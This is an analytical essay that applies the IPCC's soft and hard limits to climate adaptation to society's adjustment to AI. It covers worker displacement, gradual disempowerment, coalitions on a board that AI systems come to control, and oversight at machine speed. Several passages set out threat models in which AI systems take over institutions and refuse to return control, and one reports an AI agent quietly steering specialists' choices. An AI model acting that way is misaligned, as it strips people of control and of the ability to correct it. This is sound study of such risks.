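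Individuals and households face constraints or limits in 86 per cent of the articles, local governments in 38 per cent and national governments in 33 per cent. These differences may partly reflect what researchers choose to study. The IPCC notes that peer-reviewed work mostly covers the responses of individuals, households and communities, and that research on private companies is especially scarce.

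More seriously, the reviewers acknowledge that their coders did not record separately whether the risks people faced were tolerable or intolerable, so nobody can tell from the data whether people had reached a soft limit or were struggling but had not reached one. Even the nine most detailed studies relied on surveys, interviews, focus groups and collections of cases, and mostly described their thresholds in words rather than numbers.

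The review is therefore good evidence of which obstacles people meet, but much weaker evidence that those obstacles have pushed anyone past a limit. The IPCC's confidence ratings fit this fairly well. They are high for which constraints matter most but only medium for who is at a soft limit now.

### Barriers or limits?

Some researchers would drop the idea of a soft limit. Eisenack, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and overcoming barriers to climate change adaptation*, and Hinkel, Aerts and colleagues (2018), in *The ability of societies to adapt to twenty-first-century sea-level rise*, treat obstacles of this kind as barriers. They argue that more effort and resources could in theory overcome an obstacle that comes from people's values and institutions, so "limit" should mean something that nobody can get past. Barriers and soft limits are hard to keep apart in practice. The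 IPCC reports that policymakers in the Caribbean and the Indian Ocean regard constraints and soft limits as the same thing.

Biesbroek, Termeer and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical lenses on barriers in the governance of climate change adaptation*, trace the disagreement to two ways of looking at barriers. Through an "optimist" lens, barriers are problems that people can solve by improving how they organise and decide. Through a "pessimist" lens, they are part of the system itself, and people have little prospect of avoiding or removing them. The systematic review defends soft limits on grounds closer to the pessimist view, arguing that an obstacle people could remove one day can still be absolute at a particular time. The review adds that more researchers on the optimist side now concede that overcoming a barrier may be possible in theory but very unlikely in practice.

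One good reason to prefer the word "barrier" is that calling an unfunded seawall a limit can make a political choice look like a fact of nature, which suits whoever withheld the money. Boigu also gives the optimists some support, because the governments did eventually build the wall. But it came too late for whatever the sea had ruined by 2022, and the A$15 million the state found some years later made little difference to a resident whose garden had turned salty in 2015.

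Both sides could accept that Boigu had no usable option in 2015 and had one in 2022. An option has to arrive before the loss it is meant to prevent, so a claim that someone has reached a soft limit needs a date as well as an actor and a goal. It also needs evidence that the other options were unavailable at that date, which most climate studies don't provide.

### Five obstacles to adjusting to AI

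By inference, the same mechanism could operate where people have left decisions to AI. Suppose a city's benefits office lets an AI system decide who receives support, and claimants contest 50 refusals a week. The office wants a trained person to reconsider every one, because it will not accept families losing their income through an error nobody has looked into.

The table sorts the obstacles into five kinds, while the reviewers used eight. The climate examples come from the IPCC, but the office and its numbers are invented.

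| Obstacle | In climate adaptation | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Small farmers in Asia cannot get credit to expand measures they already use | The budget pays for 40 reviews a week |
| Law | Conservation rules in Nepal keep herders from grazing their animals in national parks | Privacy rules let reviewers open only 30 of the files |
| Information | Islanders often find climate information only in English | The supplier explains the system's reasoning in only 25 cases |
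| Skill | Some African institutions have little capacity to analyse climate threats | The caseworkers who can still judge a claim unaided have time for 15 |
| Authority | Rural communities in Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have weak links to the central government | Only a state agency can overturn a refusal, and it considers ten a week |

The office can correct at most ten refusals a week, however many are wrong. Doubling its budget would not raise that number. If the state agency let the office overturn refusals itself, the number could rise to 15, but the shortage of skilled caseworkers would prevent any further increase. To reconsider all 50, the office has to deal with all five obstacles. Someone who considered each obstacle separately might reasonably think it minor, and then be surprised when the council removed one and nothing improved.

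This is a soft limit only if the office has no other way to protect the families. If it could switch the system off and decide claims by hand again, the five obstacles would only be constraints on its preferred method. If it has too few caseworkers left for that, and no other way to catch the errors, it has reached a soft limit. To tell these cases apart, a study would have to check every option, including a return to deciding by hand, and not just record the obstacles to human review.

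### American workers who may lose jobs to AI

Researchers have measured the capacity to adjust to AI most directly in workers. Economists usually begin with *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or help with. Exposure does not measure how a person would cope with losing the job. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) therefore compare it with an index of *adaptive capacity*, workers' ability to move to other work without great loss. The index covers 356 occupations and 95.9 per cent of the US workforce.

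It has four parts:

- **Savings.** This is what the typical worker in an occupation could draw on quickly, not counting a home, a business or a car, and after subtracting unsecured debt. People with savings can look for work for longer instead of taking the first offer, though there is little evidence that they end up with better pay.
- **Age.** The larger the share of workers aged 55 or over, the lower the score. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that Americans aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44.
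- **Local labour market.** Workers in an occupation concentrated in densely populated areas, with more jobs nearby, score higher.
- **Transferable skills.** This measures how closely an occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, and gives more weight to occupations that employ many people or are growing.

To see how the weighting for skills works, suppose a clerk could move into only two occupations, each with a million jobs. One is very similar to the clerk's present work (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), but forecasters expect it to shrink by 10 per cent. The other is less similar (0.5), and they expect it to grow by 10 per cent. The clerk's score is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.1) ÷ (0.9 + 1.1), or 0.68. This is slightly below the plain average of 0.70 because the easier move is into an occupation that is expected to shrink.

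Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations. A score of 75 means the average worker in an occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75 per cent of American workers.

Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a shorter account for the Brookings Institution, that measures of exposure alone do not capture this pattern. Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce studied, are highly exposed and in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. Most do clerical and administrative work.

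Workers with nearly the same exposure to AI can differ greatly in their capacity to adapt. Marketing managers have an exposure of 60 per cent and a capacity score of 100, while the 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants (excluding legal, medical and executive ones) have an exposure of 59 per cent and a score of 14. The workers most at risk make up a larger share of the workforce in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks, than in San Jose or Seattle.

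The count of 6.1 million is uncertain. Manning and Aguirre give 3.3 million, or 2.5 per cent, in the version of the study in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Both versions place the problem in clerical work, which matters more here than the exact total. The exposure scores are also based on what models of GPT-4's generation could do, and newer systems are far more capable.

The index measures two of the five obstacles, money (through savings) and skill (through transferable skills). It does not measure law, such as the licence a clerk would need to become a nurse, or information, such as knowing which occupations will still be hiring in five years. It also does not measure authority, such as having a say in whether the employer buys an AI system, which a secretary rarely has.

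Manning and Aguirre therefore measure only some constraints, and they do not claim to have found a limit. They stress that neither exposure nor their index predicts who will lose a job. Their scores are also averages for whole occupations, so they don't show that one secretary may have a paid-off house while another is in debt.

Finding a soft limit would mean looking at particular people. An imaginary 58-year-old secretary in a college town loses her job to an AI system and is determined not to lose her home. She could train as a nursing assistant, but the course takes six months and she needs $2,500 a month to live on, or $15,000 in all. She has $4,000, which would last about seven weeks. She cannot move to a city with more jobs because she cannot afford a deposit there, and the one shop that would hire her pays less than her mortgage and bills. She has reached a soft limit because she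 cannot use any of these options now, but a grant of $11,000 would let her train, provided that it came before she spent her savings looking for work.

The index also rests on the assumption that workers will adjust to AI much as they adjusted to past job losses. Manning and Aguirre warn that this assumption may not hold if AI changes much of the economy at once. If many clerks moved into child care, for instance, they could make jobs there harder to find, even though AI does little of that work. If AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations, skills that look transferable today might not help workers change occupations. The index would then understate the difficulty facing a city with many high-scoring marketing managers.

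### Young workers

The index treats age mainly as a problem for older workers, but much of the concern about AI and jobs is for the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked employment by age and occupation using payroll records from ADP. In 2025 they found that employment had fallen more for young workers in occupations more exposed to AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Their later paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), puts employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

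Evidence from other countries is less clear. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but finds no clear fall in the total number employed. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Canadian employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests that something besides AI, such as a weak economy, contributed.

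The American and French findings are compatible with a real obstacle for people seeking a first job in an exposed occupation, but the Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about blaming AI for it. None of the three shows a soft limit, because a fall in hiring does not show what the people who were not hired did next. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a teacher may be disappointed but has found another way to earn a living. If the goal was to work as a programmer, the same graduate may have reached a limit, depending on whether a longer search, more training or a move to another city would have led to a job.

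A measure of how workers recover from losing a job also suits young people poorly. Manning and Aguirre give an occupation a higher score when fewer of its workers are over 55, citing evidence that younger workers usually recover better. They add that some studies find large losses among both the youngest and oldest workers, and that a small loss of pay early in a career can grow large over a lifetime. Someone who has never been hired has had little chance to build up savings or gain skills from experience, and may need both to get past the obstacle.

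## Hard limits: when no option is left

Money, a new law or better-trained staff can move a soft limit, but nobody can move a hard one. The IPCC, which associates hard limits largely with natural systems, includes these in its table of known limits:

| What is at risk | Hard limit | IPCC confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | Restoration and management stop working after 2°C of warming | High |
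| Coral reefs | Corals enhanced to withstand heat, and shading of reefs, stop working after 3°C | Medium |
| Crops | Changing varieties no longer offsets global production losses after 2°C | No grade |
| Fresh water on small islands | Supplies cannot recover from drought, rising seas and lower rainfall, starting between 2030 and 2060 | No grade |

The date when islands reach the hard limit on water depends on emissions. It is 2060 in a scenario with intermediate emissions, 2040 with very high emissions, and 2030 if ice sheets collapse as well.

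Of the three, only the reefs face a hard limit in the strict sense. When new varieties can no longer make up for lost harvests, some farmers can still irrigate, and people can waste less food or eat different crops. Islanders whose wells turn salty can desalinate seawater or ship water in, if someone pays for it. In both cases, one kind of response no longer works, but others remain at a higher cost. For crops, the IPCC estimates the combined cost of adaptation and remaining damage at US$63 billion at 1.5°C of warming and US$128 billion at 3°C.

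The IPCC uses the term "hard limit" even more loosely for people who retreat from the coast. It says they reach a hard limit as land becomes scarcer and less affordable, although a lack of money usually marks a soft limit. Its account of Boigu Island also ends in a hard limit that more funding might have delayed. "Hard" therefore covers both cases in which no action would work and cases in which an action would work but nobody is left who can take it. Most of the argument about AI depends on that difference.

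### Coral reefs since 2023

Reef-building corals live largely on food that algae make inside their tissues. When the water stays too warm, the corals expel the algae and turn white, and they starve if the heat lasts. Corals that divers raise in a nursery and plant on a damaged reef live in the same water, so spending more on restoration does not keep them from bleaching. At 2°C, the IPCC expects bleaching to destroy more than 90 per cent of East African reefs (high confidence).

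Evidence since the IPCC's report suggests that the limit may be below 2°C. From January 2023 to the spring of 2025, heat strong enough to cause bleaching affected about 84 per cent of the world's reef area, according to the International Coral Reef Initiative, a partnership of governments and conservation groups. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter, estimated that warm-water reefs start to die back at about 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C, and concluded that they were already passing that point.

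Florida is the clearest example of the limits of restoration. Teams there planted mainly staghorn and elkhorn corals. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Derek Manzello and colleagues reported that the 2023 marine heatwave killed at least 97 per cent of these corals in the Florida Keys and the Dry Tortugas. They call both species functionally extinct in Florida, meaning that too few colonies survive to build reef. This finding covers two species in one place, and some reef scientists, including Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland, think that other corals may adapt and that some reefs could survive 2°C of warming. The scientists disagree about how much heat corals can take, but none of them thinks money alone would solve the problem.

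### The heat a human body can bear

People have a physical limit of the same kind. Wet-bulb temperature, measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, is the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool something to in the surrounding air. Human skin is at about 35°C. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) that if the wet-bulb temperature stays above 35°C for several hours, sweating cannot carry away the heat a body produces, and even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water would overheat. They expected such conditions to begin in some regions at about 7°C of global warming.

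Sherwood and Huber derived that figure from physics. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues tested it on people in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022). Their volunteers did light activity in a chamber while the researchers steadily raised the heat or humidity until the volunteers' core temperature began to rise continuously. In humid air this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C, and in hotter, drier air it happened at lower wet-bulb temperatures. It happened below 35°C for every volunteer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Sherwood and Huber considered people at rest and Vecellio's team recorded the start of overheating rather than death. Still, the measured threshold in humid air was more than four degrees below one that had a sound physical basis.

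The IPCC lists hard limits to heat adaptation in two regions. Above 3°C of warming, it expects that people and health systems in Europe will be unable to adapt (high confidence). At 4.5°C, it expects maximum temperatures across most of South Asia to exceed what people can survive, especially people who work outdoors (low confidence). Air conditioning protects anyone who can afford it and stay inside, so the limit is hardest for outdoor workers.

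### Why institutions might stop needing people

Human biology sets no comparable limit on delegating decisions to AI, so any hard limit would have to come from the way societies work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that such a limit exists.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Firms make coffee and houses, for example, because people with wages want to buy them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of output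 has gone to pay for labour.

States also need workers to tax and soldiers to defend them, which has historically given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, because police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply a harsh rule.

AI then takes over the work. Earlier machines replaced people at narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave them no such tasks to move to. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Training an expert takes years, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Expecting automation also speeds it up, because students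 and employers stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have.

Once institutions can do without people, they have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to *rentier states*, countries that live on revenue from oil or similar sources. Their governments need little tax from citizens, so citizens have less influence over them, and the governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

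Strikes lose force as a state comes to depend less on workers. If a state collects $100 million a day, $80 million of it from taxes on workers' pay and spending, a general strike that halts half the work costs it $40 million a day, and it will probably negotiate. If AI companies pay $90 million of the $100 million years later, the same strike costs $5 million a day, and the shops and power stations stay open. Boycotts also weaken as consumers' share of all spending falls. Elections may continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

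Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state rescues people from an economy that no longer needs them, it can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can still eat, but they now depend on payments from a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Meanwhile, companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of further automation.

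*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The paper calls this loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", but it also says that people can still intervene, so its claim is about a limit that society has not reached.

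### Objections from history

Institutions have often served people badly, including the people whose work they needed most. Slave owners, for example, depended on slaves but still treated them badly. Kulveit and colleagues concede that institutions have never satisfied everyone and have at times committed atrocities. They argue that past systems relied on people, so people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

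That reply doesn't fully answer the example of slavery, which lasted for centuries. Slavery suggests that being needed protects people only if they are free to withhold what others need. States also look after many people whose work they do not need. Retired people get pensions, partly because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one as the oil money came in. Perhaps a state's dependence on labour matters more for winning political rights than for keeping them. However, pensioners' rights are upheld today by human judges and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many of them as well.

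Some groups have also lost relative power and still become better off. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution even though it began with most of the wealth. Millidge uses it to show that owning capital will not keep people in charge when the economy grows quickly. But the aristocrats' descendants live longer and more comfortably than their ancestors, which suggests that losing power need not be a disaster. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the entrepreneurs who overtook the aristocrats were people with the same bodily needs, living under laws that protected both groups.

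Whether relative disempowerment is a limit depends on people's goals. Those who want to govern themselves could reach a limit even during an economic boom, while those who want comfort and security may never reach one.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although the history of technology is full of conflict and organised resistance. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička compares a new technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. The expectation of very powerful AI might set off a social upheaval before the technology arrives, and AI's spread could then stall, reverse or take different paths in different countries.

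The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural norms that would slow the process. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, since firms have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. But Jedlička is right that they don't show resistance would fail. Their own argument implies that people have the most leverage at the start, when strikes still do damage and soldiers can still refuse orders. A society may therefore never get near the limit if it becomes alarmed early, but if it waits until the harm is obvious, its protests may put no pressure on anyone.

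### Counting the coalitions that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure how close a society is to that point. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. The theory's most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no method of combining the preferences of two or more people over three or more options can satisfy five plausible conditions at once (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

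Theorists who study such results often ask which *coalitions*, or subgroups, are *decisive*. A coalition is decisive if the whole group has to choose an option whenever every member of the coalition prefers it. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

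They identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people hold decision-making roles. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power. In *agenda control*, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

An invented planning board shows how the measures work. It has five members, and three votes carry any decision. Any three members therefore form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such coalitions.

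The city then gives votes to four AI systems. A majority of the nine members is five, so the five people can still pass a decision on their own, but only if they all agree. When one of them retires and the city leaves the seat empty, a majority of the eight remaining members is still five, so the four remaining people cannot pass anything without an AI system's vote. They can still block a decision, because the four AI systems also need a fifth vote. Finally, the city replaces another person with a fifth AI system. The AI systems can now pass anything they all agree on, and the three remaining people cannot stop them.

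| Members | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, all human | Can the people block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 5 people, 4 AI systems | 5 | 126 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 people, 4 AI systems | 5 | 56 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 people, 5 AI systems | 5 | 56 | 0 | No |

No step changed more than a few seats, and each might have seemed reasonable to the city. Even at the end, 55 of the 56 minimal coalitions include at least one person. But if the five AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, none of those 55 coalitions ever forms, and the AI systems decide everything. Anyone who applies the measures has to look at both the board's rules and how its members vote.

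Moon and Boudreaux mathematically derive an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and they suggest monitoring how far a society is from it. In social choice theory such a coalition is an *oligarchy*, and each member can block a decision, as *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) notes in reviewing work on Arrow's theorem.

This description is not specific to a loss of control to AI. It also fits a human dictator and a jury of twelve that must be unanimous, since the only coalition that can reach a verdict is all twelve jurors. These cases differ from the planning board in who makes up the coalition. For a threshold short of the end state, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The right minimum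 would depend on what makes decisions in each area legitimate and reversible.

Agenda control is harder to count. Suppose the original board of five people receives 20 proposals for a site, and an AI system selects three for the board to consider. Every minimal coalition is still human, but none can choose any of the other 17 proposals. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this pathway practically invisible, because people do not know about the options they never see. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which proposes judging AI systems by the conditions of social choice theory, describes the fault as a violation of one of them, *non-imposition*, which requires that the group be able to choose any of the alternatives.

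People can also see every option and still let an AI system choose for them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI agent and make a policy recommendation. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

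The trial shows that a coalition can formally consist only of humans while an AI system's leanings determine most of its decisions. It does not show that specialists would accept a bad option, because both options were defensible. Moon and Boudreaux's measures would need to be supplemented with evidence of the AI's influence, such as how often people overrule it, which Boudreaux lists among the warning signs.

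Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would be in control and would have to decide to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. In the IPCC's terms, the third reason is only a soft limit. The second might be soft as well, if people can relearn the skills in time. Only the first looks like a hard limit, and even that depends on whether anyone can overrule the decision-makers. A city council can dissolve the planning board, for example, so losing the board to AI becomes permanent only if AI also controls the council, the courts and every other body that could overrule it.

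### Checking at machine speed

The speed of human thought is the closest equivalent, in adapting to AI, to the body's limit in the heat. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee closely. Suppose a person can properly check 100 decisions a day. A system that makes a million decisions a day needs 10,000 checkers, which is expensive but possible. One that makes ten billion needs 100 million checkers, more people than most countries have.

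At that volume, no amount of money would let people approve each decision before it takes effect. But they could slow the system down, let it make fewer kinds of decision, or check its rules and a sample of its results. Outdoor workers, similarly, can move their shifts to the night when the afternoons become unbearable. The limit is hard only if people insist on both the volume and the individual check. Usually they chose the volume to save money or keep up with rivals, and they could reduce it if they accepted higher costs or a weaker competitive position.

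They could also have other AI systems do the checking. That would catch many errors, but it would not satisfy a defendant who wants a human judge. It also leaves open who would check those systems.

### Skills that no living person holds

If nobody alive can do a job without AI, people cannot immediately take it back over. Some evidence suggests that relying on AI weakens people's own performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in trials after only about ten minutes of help. Whether the loss of a skill is a hard limit depends on whether people can regain it.

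In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how a community could lose its general knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. When people work something out for themselves, they also add to the shared stock. An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice spares them the effort, so the stock shrinks. A summary by the MIT Stone Center, which studies the future of work, describes a tipping point in the size of that stock. In some cases the model predicts that general knowledge eventually vanishes, although everyone still gets excellent advice.

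This result comes from a model, and nobody has observed such a collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that, in the model, better ways of pooling what people know always make the community more resilient, so an option remains.

Outside the model, a lost skill can be relearned, unlike an extinct species, which cannot be brought back. People wrote the first computer programs and read the first X-rays without anyone to teach them, and their successors would have textbooks, recordings and perhaps an AI system to teach them. But relearning could take years, so the loss might be as final as any physical limit for a goal with a deadline, such as finding enough skilled operators to keep a country's power grid running this winter. It is still a soft limit for the goal of eventually running the grid again.

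*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions would not rebuild capacity they had lost. Sahoo imagines a government run largely by AI that is more capable than people, where urgent crises keep drawing experts away from long-term work. Once the government's capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it is possible in theory but would compete for money with crisis response and with AI that already does the job. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity reaches the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. The simulation is speculative and these figures depend on its assumptions, so they are not forecasts to plan by. Sahoo calls the result irreversible, but by the IPCC's definition it is a soft limit, because a remedy exists and people choose not to fund it.

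### Lost bargaining power

Losing bargaining power is closer to a hard limit than losing a skill. Someone who has lost a skill can start practising again, but a worker whose strike no longer disrupts anything cannot regain bargaining power by striking harder. If automated police can also predict and break up protests, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, even revolt may stop being an option, and the people affected might have nothing left to try.

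Even when the public has no options left, whoever controls the AI systems could still share the profits, restore powers to an elected parliament or put people back in the police. The same limit is therefore hard for the public but soft for a ruling group, which could remove it by choosing to. It is hard for both if the AI systems themselves are in control and refuse to give it up. A coral reef's limit is different because no ruler's decision could enable the reef to live in hotter water.

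AI might also give people back some of their power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest *AI delegates*, systems that would argue faithfully for a person's interests and keep up with the AI systems on the other side. A tenant could have one negotiate with a landlord's software. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes AI that helps people decide how to vote on hundreds of ballot questions, far more than anyone could study alone. If such tools worked, they would make some forms of public control stronger than they are now, so losing older forms would matter less.

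This is a serious objection to the idea that delegation leads only one way, but a delegate can advise its owner without giving them anything to bargain with. The striking workers in the earlier example lack leverage, and even a brilliant negotiator could not make the state lose more than $5 million a day. A voter's proxy can do more, because the vote still matters if officials carry out the result. But if voters adopt their proxies' leanings as readily as the specialists adopted their agent's, whoever shapes the proxies would influence the election. Such tools would be most useful while people still have votes and money and can still judge the advice.

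### Competition between states

A government may want to keep people in charge but feel unable to, because if it slows the use of AI in its army and economy, a rival that doesn't may overtake it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries forgo the benefits of AI, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. The cautious country might have to choose between losing control to AI at home and losing it to a stronger rival.

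Governments could agree to keep people in certain military and political decisions and inspect one another to see that they do, an option none of them has alone. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people can keep meaningful agency only if global security arrangements maintain enough stability among competitors. Agreement might be very hard to reach, since each state would fear that others were cheating, but nothing physical prevents it.

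A low-lying island is in a similar position once no wall can hold back the sea. Its own emissions are too small to matter, but the large emitters could still slow the rise. The IPCC would still call the island's limit hard, because emission cuts do not count as adaptation. By that standard, a single state could reach a hard limit even if signing a treaty with other states would save it.

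## When change is faster than adjustment

A treaty between rival states could take many years to negotiate, and it would be of little use if people lost control of AI before it was agreed. The speed of change alone can create a limit to adaptation, even when good options exist.

The IPCC reports that more and more species are responding to climate change, for example by breeding or migrating at different times of year. But it finds with high confidence that these responses may not be enough to cope with the rate of change, and assessments suggest that some species will die out despite responding.

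Suppose a plant grows in a belt of suitable climate 10 kilometres wide. Warming shifts the belt north by 400 metres a year, but the plant's seeds spread only 200 metres a year. After 50 years the belt has left the whole population behind, even though there was always suitable ground further north. If the belt had moved at 200 metres a year, the plant could have followed it any distance.

People can see a change coming and prepare for it, so a society may not behave like the plant. The IPCC finds with medium confidence that the rate, extent and timing of climate hazards largely determine the hard limits of natural systems but seem to matter less for the soft limits of human systems, which depend more on money and governance. But governments also take time to act. Most of the human responses the IPCC found in published research were small changes to usual practice, and it found almost no evidence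 of responses that were at once widespread, rapid and a challenge to existing norms.

### Institutions that change too slowly

In *From barriers to limits to climate change adaptation*, Barnett, Evans and colleagues (2015) compared six cases in Australia, including the Alps, the Great Barrier Reef and the Torres Strait islands, to find out why adaptation fails. They identify *path dependency* as the common cause. Institutions tend to go on as before because rules, expensive equipment and people's expectations have built up around the way they work. People could in theory change these institutions, but Barnett and colleagues argue that the obstacle becomes a limit in practice when the institution changes more slowly than the climate.

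Ski resorts in the Australian Alps, for example, make artificial snow as natural snow declines. Cost and a shortage of water now limit how much they can make. Even if they solve both problems, the nights may by then be too warm to make snow. As on Boigu, the soft limit could then become a hard one.

Political change has been slower in the Macquarie Marshes, a large wetland in New South Wales. Dams and irrigation now take half or more of the water that used to reach wetlands of this kind. Governments have bought some of it back, and the flow reserved for the marshes almost doubled between 2000 and 2013. But upstream irrigators still have the most influence over who gets water, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that the rest of the reallocation will happen.

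Their evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The researchers relied on published work, a few workshops and between five and 36 interviews per case, and they did not quantify how fast any institution changes. In the marshes, they point out, dams and diversions have a much larger effect than climate change, so slower climate change would not have helped much. On Boigu, they feared that money for sea defences might come too slowly or not at all. The island got its seawall seven years after they published, which fits the fear of delay better than the fear that the money would never come.

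### The last date for a decision

Dutch water researchers had already developed a way to estimate when this problem will arise. *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change and sea level rise* (Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2010) starts with the measure already in place and examines how much change it can withstand, whereas planners often start with a climate forecast and work out the damage it implies. The point at which the measure no longer meets its goal is called an *adaptation tipping point*.

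Suppose a barrier can cope with 50 centimetres of sea level rise. It will reach its tipping point in 100 years if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, or in 50 years at 10 millimetres a year. If the forecast changes, engineers only have to recalculate the date, because the barrier can still cope with the same 50 centimetres.

When one measure reaches its tipping point, another may be able to take over, so a tipping point is not yet a limit. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) shows the possible sequences of measures on a chart that looks like a metro map. Each line is a measure that ends at its tipping point, and planners can change to another line before that point. They also choose signs to monitor, such as the rate of sea level rise, and agree in advance which readings should prompt a change. Juhola and colleagues propose looking for limits along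 such pathways.

The new measure has to work before the old one fails. Planners therefore need to know its *lead time*, the time it takes to choose, approve, pay for and build it. This gives a simple rule:

> latest decision date = expected failure date − lead time

The Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates across the river near Woolwich, protects London from storm surges. The Environment Agency, which runs it, wants an upgraded or new defence in operation by 2070 and plans to choose one by 2040, 30 years earlier, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The deadline for choosing was previously 2050, but the agency brought it forward to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction starts. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options, including improving the present barrier and building a new one further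 downstream.

Allowing thirty years for one piece of engineering matches experience. In *Before the flood* on e-mc2.gr, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke points out that London got its barrier 31 years after the 1953 flood, and she criticises the agency for waiting.

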